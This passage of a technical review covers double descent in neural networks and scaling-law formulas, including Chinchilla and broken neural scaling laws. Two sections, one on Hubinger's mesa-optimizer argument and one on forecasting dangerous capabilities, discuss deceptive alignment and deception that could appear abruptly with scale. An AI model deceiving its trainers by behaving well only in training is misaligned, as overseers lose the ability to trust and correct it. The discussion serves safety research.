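- if the EMC is close to $n$, a change that raises it may lower or raise test error.

### Three ways to cross the threshold

Nakkiran and colleagues first varied model size by training versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, with different numbers of filters per layer. They gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, which stayed fixed throughout training, and trained each network for 4,000 epochs. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which training error reached zero, and then fell again as width increased to the standard ResNet18 size. Adding label noise, data augmentation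 or training samples made the data harder to fit, so it took a larger network to reach zero training error, and the peak in test error also moved to larger networks.

The second experiment followed single networks through training, with 20% label noise. A large ResNet18's test error fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again. A medium-sized network barely fitted the data by the end of training, so its test error fell and then rose, and stopping early gave the lowest error. Small networks never fitted the data, and their test error fell throughout. Arpit and colleagues had already seen held-out accuracy peak and then decline as networks fitted noisy labels. The new finding was that accuracy could recover later. This recovery occurred with three optimizers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule. With 10% label noise, the final error could be lower than the first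 minimum.

In the third experiment, more data sometimes made results worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 samples. The larger dataset generally lowered test loss, but fitting it required a larger model, so the peak in test loss moved to larger model sizes. At some sizes, the model trained on 18,000 samples was near its peak while the one trained on 4,000 was already past its own, so 4.5 times as much data gave a higher test loss. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of sizes, so quadrupling the data brought no improvement there.

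### Peaks without label noise

Label noise made every form of the effect stronger. The table gives the results without it.

| Data | Network and optimizer | Peak as model size grows | Peak during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer convolutional, SGD | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 5-layer convolutional, Adam | Yes | Not reported |
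| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | 5-layer convolutional, SGD | Yes | No |
| German to English | Transformer, Adam | Yes | No |
| English to French | Transformer, Adam | Yes | No |

Test error can peak as model size grows even without deliberate label noise, but the peak during training appeared only with it. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for data that the model family cannot represent well. They imagine wrong labels produced by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. A perfect classifier could then make no errors, but the network would show the same peak as with random noise.

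### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression shows how such a peak can arise. Suppose there are $n$ training points with $p$ independent Gaussian features each, and that the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Below the threshold, least squares gives one best fit. Above it, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The average contribution of the noise to the squared test error is

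$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ for } p<n-1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ for } p>n+1.$$

With $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$, this is 1.02 at $p=50$, 25 at $p=105$ and 0.11 at $p=1{,}000$. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the limits for large dimensions, $p/(n-p)$ and $n/(p-n)$. These omit the −1 in the denominator, which matters only near the threshold. At $p=105$, the limit gives 20 instead of 25.

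The peak in test error comes from data points that add little new information. With 100 features, the first 99 points leave only one direction undetermined, and the hundredth point may extend just 0.1 units along it. If noise shifts that point's label by 1, fitting it exactly means changing the weights by 10 in that direction, which ruins predictions for new inputs. With 1,000 features, the hundredth point extends about 30 units outside the span of the others, so a change of about 1/30 is enough to fit the same error.

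The formula omits the bias, the part of the true signal that the model misses. If the true weights are $\beta$, the bias term above the threshold is $(1-n/p)\|\beta\|^2$. With 100 points and 1,000 features, the data cover a tenth of the directions, so the model misses 90% of the signal's squared length. A larger model therefore does better only if the extra features help to represent the target. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyzes such a case, with many features that are each too weak for anyone to pick out the best in advance.

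The two terms together explain how more data can increase the error. With 1,000 features, $\|\beta\|=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, training on 900 samples gives a bias term of 0.10 and a noise term of 0.09, for a total error of 0.19. With 990 samples, the bias term drops to 0.01 but the noise term rises to 1.10, so the error is almost six times as large. With 2,000 samples, the error is only 0.01.

Nakkiran and colleagues believe that something similar happens in deep networks, but they left the mechanism open. In one experiment that fits this idea, they combined the votes of five networks on every test image, with each network trained on its own random label noise. Voting helped most near the threshold, where each network should be most sensitive to its own noise. The peak during training may have a further cause. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites analyses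 of linear models in which label noise and differences in how fast features are learned can produce this peak.

### How much the hypothesis predicts

Nakkiran and colleagues call their hypothesis informal. They set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1 by rule of thumb, do not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger, and cannot predict how wide the critical region will be. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever a larger model does worse, one can say it falls in the critical region. The predicted location of the test error peak is easier to test, because training error shows where the threshold is. In their experiments, the peak moved with the threshold.

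The second descent does not always occur. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026) describes a customer-support recommender with 37 million parameters, trained on noisy data for 200 epochs. Its validation score (1 is perfect) peaked at 0.74 in epoch 16, then fell to 0.29 by the end of training without recovering. Changing the model size and regularization did produce a recovery.

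### Early stopping and regularization

Early stopping usually removes the peak in test error. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because a network never reaches the threshold if training stops before it fits the data. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where test error still peaked at an intermediate model size even when they stopped training each network at its best epoch. They saw no case where more data hurt test performance under optimal early stopping.

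A well-chosen penalty on large weights can also remove double descent. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss. When the training points barely extend in some direction, the data matrix has a small singular value $\gamma$. Ordinary least squares multiplies the noise variance in that direction by $1/\gamma^2$, while ridge regression multiplies it by $\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+\lambda)^2$. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, these factors are 100 and about 0.01.

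"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" proves that for ridge regression with independent Gaussian features and the best penalty $\lambda$, expected test error never rises as samples are added. It proves a similar result for model size, and tuned penalties also smoothed the test error curves of convolutional networks. But the paper also constructs a non-Gaussian example, with noise that varies between inputs, where more data raises expected test error even with the best ridge penalty.

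### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, questioned whether the curves of Belkin and colleagues conflict with the classical U-shape. In the decision-tree experiment, the parameter count rises first because a single tree gets more leaves and then, once that tree can grow no further, because the model averages more trees. Test error is U-shaped or L-shaped in the number of leaves and in the number of trees, and the second descent begins exactly where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

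Linear regression has a similar switch. Up to $p=n$, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond that, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the features into $n$ combinations, without using the labels, and then fitting $n$ coefficients. Adding more features improves the combinations without increasing the number of coefficients to fit.

Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. In all the methods they studied, a prediction is a weighted sum of the $n$ training labels. Their measure is $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over test inputs. For example, averaging the labels of the $k$ nearest neighbors uses $n/k$ effective parameters. The double-descent curves became ordinary U-shapes when plotted against this number.

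In the regression example above, the measure equals $n$ times the noise factor, which gives about 102 effective parameters at $p=50$, 2,500 at $p=105$ and only 11 at $p=1{,}000$. This explains the second descent, but the measure reflects sensitivity to label noise, so we would expect error to rise when it is high. Computing it also requires a trained model. Curth and colleagues limited their claims to methods other than deep learning and left deep networks for future work.

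### Language models and repeated data

Double descent rarely appears when researchers scale up language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) suggests that ordinary practice suppresses it through explicit regularization, early stopping and the implicit effects of SGD. The paper treats double descent as an edge case whose main value has been to make researchers reconsider memorization and the bias-variance trade-off. Another, simpler reason is that language models can be far too small for their training data to reach the interpolation threshold. The 8-billion-parameter example from Morris and colleagues could memorize only one two-thousandth of its training data.

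That may change as developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on 200 million tokens. Too many epochs or too many parameters raised the test loss. Even with the number of epochs and the learning rate tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They trained no larger model to see whether the loss would fall again. Raising weight decay to as much as 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, made the loss fall steadily as model size increased, a result they linked to the theory of regularized regression.

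Later work also supports tuning weight decay when data is limited. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that earlier recipes for limited data can make loss rise as computing power increases. Results improved steadily when they tuned settings such as weight decay to the model's size and averaged the predictions of several models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that strong weight decay also helps diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise instead of predicting one token after another.

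*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the most direct search for a second descent in language models, with 24,000 runs across model sizes, dataset sizes and numbers of epochs. For a fixed amount of data, loss was usually U-shaped in model size, and only a minority of runs showed double descent.

Repeating only part of the data produces a different peak. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) took 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10% from a smaller, repeated pool, and varied the pool's size while keeping those shares fixed. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was usually 1% to 4% higher than without repetition. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, which did no better than a run without repetition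 that used 67% of the computing power. Linear regression with duplicated samples has a similar peak, so the cause is probably not specific to transformers.

### Diffusion models and averaged predictions

In diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, the second descent can end at a higher test loss than the first. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained diffusion models on $n$ photographs of faces, each with $m$ fixed noise patterns, and solved a simplified model mathematically. In the simplified model, test loss starts to rise when the number of parameters is around $n$ but peaks only at around $nm$. It then falls to a plateau higher than its first minimum.

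The plateau is high because a model that removes noise perfectly from its training images has learned to reproduce them. Training favors one kind of solution, as in regression, but here that solution memorizes the training images. In common set-ups each image appears with about 2,000 noise patterns, so the peak lies far beyond practical model sizes and developers see only the rise before it. If the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues applies here, its critical region must span a factor of about 2,000 in model size. Early stopping removed both the peak and the plateau in the experiments, as did a ridge penalty in the theory, and the largest models then did best.

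For classifiers, much of the peak seems to come from relying on a single set of weights. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, bounded a trained model's excess test loss by a sum of four terms:

- a term for the mismatch between the model class and the data;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right parameters;
- the cost of starting from an imperfect prior, meaning the initial probabilities of different weights;
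- the cost of using the single best fit instead of averaging over all plausible ones.

The second term never shrinks as the model class grows, so it cannot cause the second descent. To test the fourth, they compared convolutional networks trained by SGD with an average over networks from a noisier procedure, which samples weights roughly in proportion to their probability given the data. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, test loss had a clear peak for the SGD networks but not for the average. With entirely random labels, where the first term is zero, the loss near the peak was 8.66 nats for SGD and 2.30 for the average. Guessing evenly among the ten classes also gives 2.30, so the average was about as unsure as it should have been. The higher SGD loss came from confident wrong predictions.

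Cheng and Spiegel say that the cause of double descent is still not well understood in general. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists have rigorously described the curve in linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods, but still lack a complete theory for deep networks.

### The argument about simplicity in AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have used double descent to argue about which solutions large networks find. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019), Evan Hubinger reasoned that many solutions fit the data perfectly past the threshold, so low test error must come from SGD's bias toward simple ones. Hubinger worried that this bias could favor mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal,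 because a search procedure can produce many behaviors from a short description. The bias might also favor deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. Hubinger later added that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. Rohin Shah doubted that double descent occurs in most realistic settings and expected powerful AI systems to stay far below the threshold. Other critics pointed out that early stopping removes the effect, and that "simple" can mean either a smooth function or a short description, of which only the second is very relevant to mesa-optimizers. Evidence from language models mostly supports Shah's view that large models, at least so far, have been below the threshold. Hubinger's claim about simplicity also has some support, since Wilson notes that larger models can be more compressible during the second descent. But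 a compressible network need not contain a search procedure, so double descent is at most weak evidence for mesa-optimizers.

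## Formulas that predict error from scale

Test error usually falls steadily as networks and datasets grow, except near the interpolation threshold. A formula for this decline could let developers train a series of small networks and calculate how well a large one would do before paying to train it. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019), presented at ICLR 2020, proposed such a formula. "Generalization error" in the title means test error.

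Their formula uses power laws, which have the form $y=bx^{-c}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log y=\log b-c\log x$, so a power law is a straight line with slope $-c$ when both axes are logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in $x$ multiplies $y$ by $10^{-c}$, which is about 0.32 for $c=0.5$. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that error follows a power law in the amount of data, but they had to search for a good model at large scale. Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted a single formula for both data and model size, with a fixed rule for enlarging the network so that they would not have to search.

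### From five criteria to a formula

They trained networks at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and dataset size for each dataset. With the amount of data held fixed, error fell roughly as a power law in model size and then levelled off at a height that depended on the data. The same happened with the roles reversed. From this they set five criteria for a formula with $n$ data points and $m$ parameters:

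- error equals that of random guessing when either $n$ or $m$ goes to zero;
- for fixed $n$, error falls as a power law in $m$ and then levels off;
- for fixed $m$, error falls as a power law in $n$ and then levels off;
- some irreducible error always remains;
- the curve is smooth and never rises.

The second and third criteria suggest a sum. When the model is very large, only a power law in $n$ and a constant should be left, and when the dataset is very large, only a power law in $m$ and a constant. The simplest formula that does both is

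$$\tilde\epsilon(n,m)=a\,n^{-\alpha}+b\,m^{-\beta}+c.$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast more data and more parameters help, $a$ and $b$ convert sizes into error, and $c$ is the floor. This sum grows without limit as $n$ or $m$ shrinks, which breaks the first criterion, so Rosenfeld and colleagues wrapped it in an envelope:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_0\left|\frac{\tilde\epsilon}{\tilde\epsilon-i\eta}\right|=\epsilon_0\,\frac{\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\tilde\epsilon^2+\eta^2}}.$$

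Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error of random guessing. When $\tilde\epsilon$ is much larger than $\eta$, the fraction is close to 1, so the predicted error is close to $\epsilon_0$. When $\tilde\epsilon$ is much smaller than $\eta$, the predicted error is about $\epsilon_0\tilde\epsilon/\eta$, which is the original sum multiplied by a constant. They chose this envelope for convenience and did not derive it from theory.

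A simple example has $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, and ignores the envelope. For a fixed number of epochs, the computation needed for training is proportional to $mn$. With $n=m=10^7$, the error is 0.00063. With $n=10^6$ and $m=10^8$, the product is still $10^{14}$, but the error is 0.0011, because having less data raises the error more than the extra parameters lower it. Even an infinitely large model would only reduce it to 0.0010. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived the combination that needs the least computation for any target error. It satisfies $\alpha a n^{-\alpha}=\beta b m^{-\beta}$, which in this example means $n=m$.

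### Tests on nine datasets

They tested the formula on six image-classification datasets and three collections of text. On ImageNet, the smallest network had 1/4,096 as many parameters as the full one, and the smallest training set had 1/64 of the images. When they fitted the formula to 90% of the combinations of network size and training-set size and predicted the error for the rest, the mean deviation was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%.

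Predicting error at larger scales from smaller ones is harder. When fitted only to networks with up to 1/16 of the parameters, trained on up to 1/8 of the data, the formula predicted the error of all larger combinations with a mean deviation of 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. These are percentages of the error itself, so 4.5% of a 30% error rate is 1.35 points. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in this mean, so the standard deviations also matter. They were 4.7% on ImageNet and 1.7% on WikiText-103. Extrapolation was poor when the small networks were still close to random guessing, as they were on three of the smaller image datasets.

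All the networks for a given dataset used the same hyperparameters, so the formula predicts the error those settings will give at a larger scale. Settings tuned for that scale may do better. The formula also cannot describe double descent, because its curve never rises. According to a footnote, error does eventually increase, and on one dataset of video stills it rose slightly for the largest networks while training error did not, a sign of overfitting.

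### Compute-optimal training

The same sum became the standard formula for language models through Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted it to the final losses of more than 400 models, with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the exact constants from comments in the paper's source files:

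$$L=406.4\,N^{-0.3392}+410.7\,D^{-0.2849}+1.6934.$$

Training takes about $C=6ND$ arithmetic operations. Substituting $D=C/6N$ and minimizing the loss gives a best model size proportional to $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and a best number of tokens proportional to $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because the two exponents are nearly equal. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

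Hoffmann and colleagues used this ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.92. It gives a loss of 1.96 for a model four times as large trained on a quarter of the tokens, which would take the same computation. The earlier models GPT-3 and Gopher had roughly these proportions, with only one or two tokens per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The rule minimizes loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers often train smaller models on far more data than it recommends.

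Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 data points taken from the original paper. They estimated the constant above $D$ as 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' 410.7. They also found the published confidence intervals implausibly narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this for the exponent that sets the best model size, finding that its interval should be more than forty times as wide. The estimate of that exponent remained about 0.5, which still supports the advice to increase parameters and data together.

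### How far the fits can be trusted

A formula can fit existing models well and still predict the loss of larger ones badly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that Hoffmann's formula described the original data well when they fitted it to all the runs. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions got worse across a 50-fold gap in compute, and worse still across larger gaps.

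Linear regression suggests what Hoffmann's formula leaves out. When a linear model is trained by SGD, its test error has four parts: irreducible noise, error from having too few features, error from too little training, and error from the randomness of small batches. Hoffmann's three terms correspond to the first three. Li and Maddison's alternative formula treats training as noisy descent on a quadratic loss, which adds the fourth part and lets them predict the effect of batch size. It extrapolated better than Hoffmann's formula, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs they fitted it to.

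Even with the right formula, the data may not determine its constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method, which runs a local search from each of about 3,000 starting points and keeps the best result, to four published sets of training runs. They then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, these equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

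Part of the disagreement came from poor optimization, since the standard fits had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization does not eliminate it. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. Over a limited range, a low floor with a slow decline looks much like a higher floor with a fast one. Compute forecasts are also very sensitive to small differences in loss. Lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about 1.8 times the compute, according to Hoffmann's formula.

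Accuracy on downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions, matters more to users than loss but is harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

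The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets looked better. Another task had a clean trend in one study and a non-monotonic one in a second study that used fewer answer choices. But some irregular results may have simple causes. One task seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and also concluded that scaling laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

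### Power laws with breaks

Rosenfeld's criteria rule out curves that rise, and a single power law also cannot describe a task on which models make no progress for a long time and then improve quickly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves, borrowing a type of function that is common in astrophysics. They presented an early version at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety, and the paper was a poster at the main ICLR conference in 2023. The formula is

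$$y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\,B_2(x)\cdots B_n(x),\qquad B_i(x)=\big[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{-c_if_i},$$

where $y$ is a measure of performance, such as test error, and $x$ is whatever is being scaled, such as data, parameters or compute. Unlike in Rosenfeld's formula, $n$ is the number of breaks, the points where one power law gives way to another. Each factor $B_i$ produces one break. The constants are:

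- $a$, the value that $y$ approaches as $x$ grows without limit;
- $b$, which shifts the whole curve up or down on logarithmic axes;
- $c_0$, which sets the first slope, and is zero if the curve starts in a flat region of random guessing;
- $d_i$, the value of $x$ at which break $i$ occurs;
- $c_i$, the change in slope at that break;
- $f_i$, the width of the break, with small values giving a sharp corner and large ones a gradual bend.

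When $a=0$, the curve is close to $bx^{-c_0}$ far below $d_1$, because the factor $B_1$ is close to 1 there. Far above $d_1$, $B_1$ is close to $(x/d_1)^{-c_1}$, so the curve is roughly proportional to $x^{-(c_0+c_1)}$ and rises if $c_0+c_1$ is negative. Two breaks are therefore enough for a curve that falls, rises and falls again.

Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the formula, and they judged it by how well it predicted larger-scale points left out of the fit.

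### How well broken power laws extrapolate

They compared it with four simpler formulas on an existing benchmark, where $x$ was the size of the training set. The broken law extrapolated best on 69.44% of the 72 image-classification tasks, compared with 13.89% for the next-best formula, and on 75% of the 20 language tasks. It also extrapolated two double-descent curves from Nakkiran's translation experiments, which none of the four simpler formulas could do because their curves cannot change direction.

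The average includes some large failures. In the paper's figures, the broken law was best in 15 of 18 comparisons on ImageNet but in only 8 of 18 on Caltech101, a smaller set of object photographs. In five of the Caltech101 comparisons it was the worst of the five formulas, with typical errors of about 15% to 20%.

The method also leaves choices to the person fitting the curve. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few points used for fitting and keeping the number of breaks that predicts them best. They suggest deciding whether to crop early points the same way, because data from before a sharp break often does little to help predict what follows. This is a reasonable way to limit overfitting because it doesn't use the final test points, but it requires more data. In one set of examples, they fitted seven sizes of GPT-3 to predict the eighth.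 A one-break curve has six constants, so seven points barely test the fit. They report that many other tasks needed considerably more points because results varied too much between runs.

Independent results are less favorable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the broken law to predict downstream accuracy from average validation loss. They supplied the true future loss, so only the accuracy had to be predicted. The broken law's mean error was lower than that of a simple S-shaped curve on four of ten benchmarks and higher on the other six. Both methods had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. Hu and colleagues' own predictor, a small neural network trained on thousands of accuracy curves, beat the broken law on nine of the ten benchmarks when given only the first 20% of each run. Their test covers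 only one use of the broken law, but it is one of the uses Caballero and colleagues claimed for it.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a successor that handles several inputs at once, such as model size, data and training steps. They credit Rosenfeld and colleagues with the first formula of this kind. In their tests, the new formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, while neither the additive sum nor its extension for repeated data was best on any task. The other competitors were all simplified versions of the new formula, so an independent comparison would be useful here too.

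### Why a sharp break gives no warning

Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Test performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. To extrapolate the curve accurately, they needed results from datasets of up to 720 examples. When they replaced those results with noiseless points generated from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to about 415.

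The table shows why by comparing a sharp break with a gradual one. Both curves have a single break, with $a=0$, $b=1$, $c_0=0$, $c_1=1$ and $d_1=1{,}000$, so they are flat at first and later fall in proportion to $1/x$.

| $x$ | Sharp break, $f_1=0.1$ | Gradual break, $f_1=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $1-10^{-11}$ | 0.909 |
| 500 | 0.9999 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.933 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.091 |

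At $x=100$, the gradual curve has dropped by 9%, while the sharp one differs from a flat line by one part in a hundred billion. If single runs vary by 1%, it would take an average of about $10^{18}$ runs to reduce the noise to the size of that difference. With $f_1=0.05$, the difference would be about $5\times10^{-22}$, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register next to 1. A second sharp break far beyond the data is equally undetectable, however well the formula fits the first. Caballero has likewise said in an online comment that, given very many runs, one can predict a sufficiently gradual break but not a sufficiently sharp one.

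The 2026 formula has the same limit. It accurately extrapolated performance on a task where networks show no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, but only when some of the fitted points were close enough to each break.

### Forecasting dangerous capabilities

Caballero and colleagues present their formula partly as a contribution to AI safety. They argue that better extrapolation could help researchers foresee new capabilities, such as reasoning, and new behaviors, such as deception. They acknowledge that the formula could also speed up work on capabilities, but argue that safety researchers could use it to predict how well their methods will scale.

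The limit on prediction weakens this argument most in the cases that matter most, such as deception. Researchers could extrapolate from smaller models if deception increased gradually with scale, but if it appeared abruptly, results from those models would look the same whether the break was just ahead or did not exist. A flat curve is therefore not evidence that a larger model will be safe. Researchers would have to train models close to the break to find it, and by then they might already have built a system that deceives them. Averaging more than 1,000 runs per point, as in the addition experiment, is also not feasible for the largest models.

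Lourie and colleagues note that some sudden jumps in performance become gradual under a different metric, which would give researchers an earlier signal to extrapolate from, though other jumps remain abrupt under any metric. Gathering enough data points is also expensive, and Caballero and colleagues warn that large companies may end up with much better foresight than universities.
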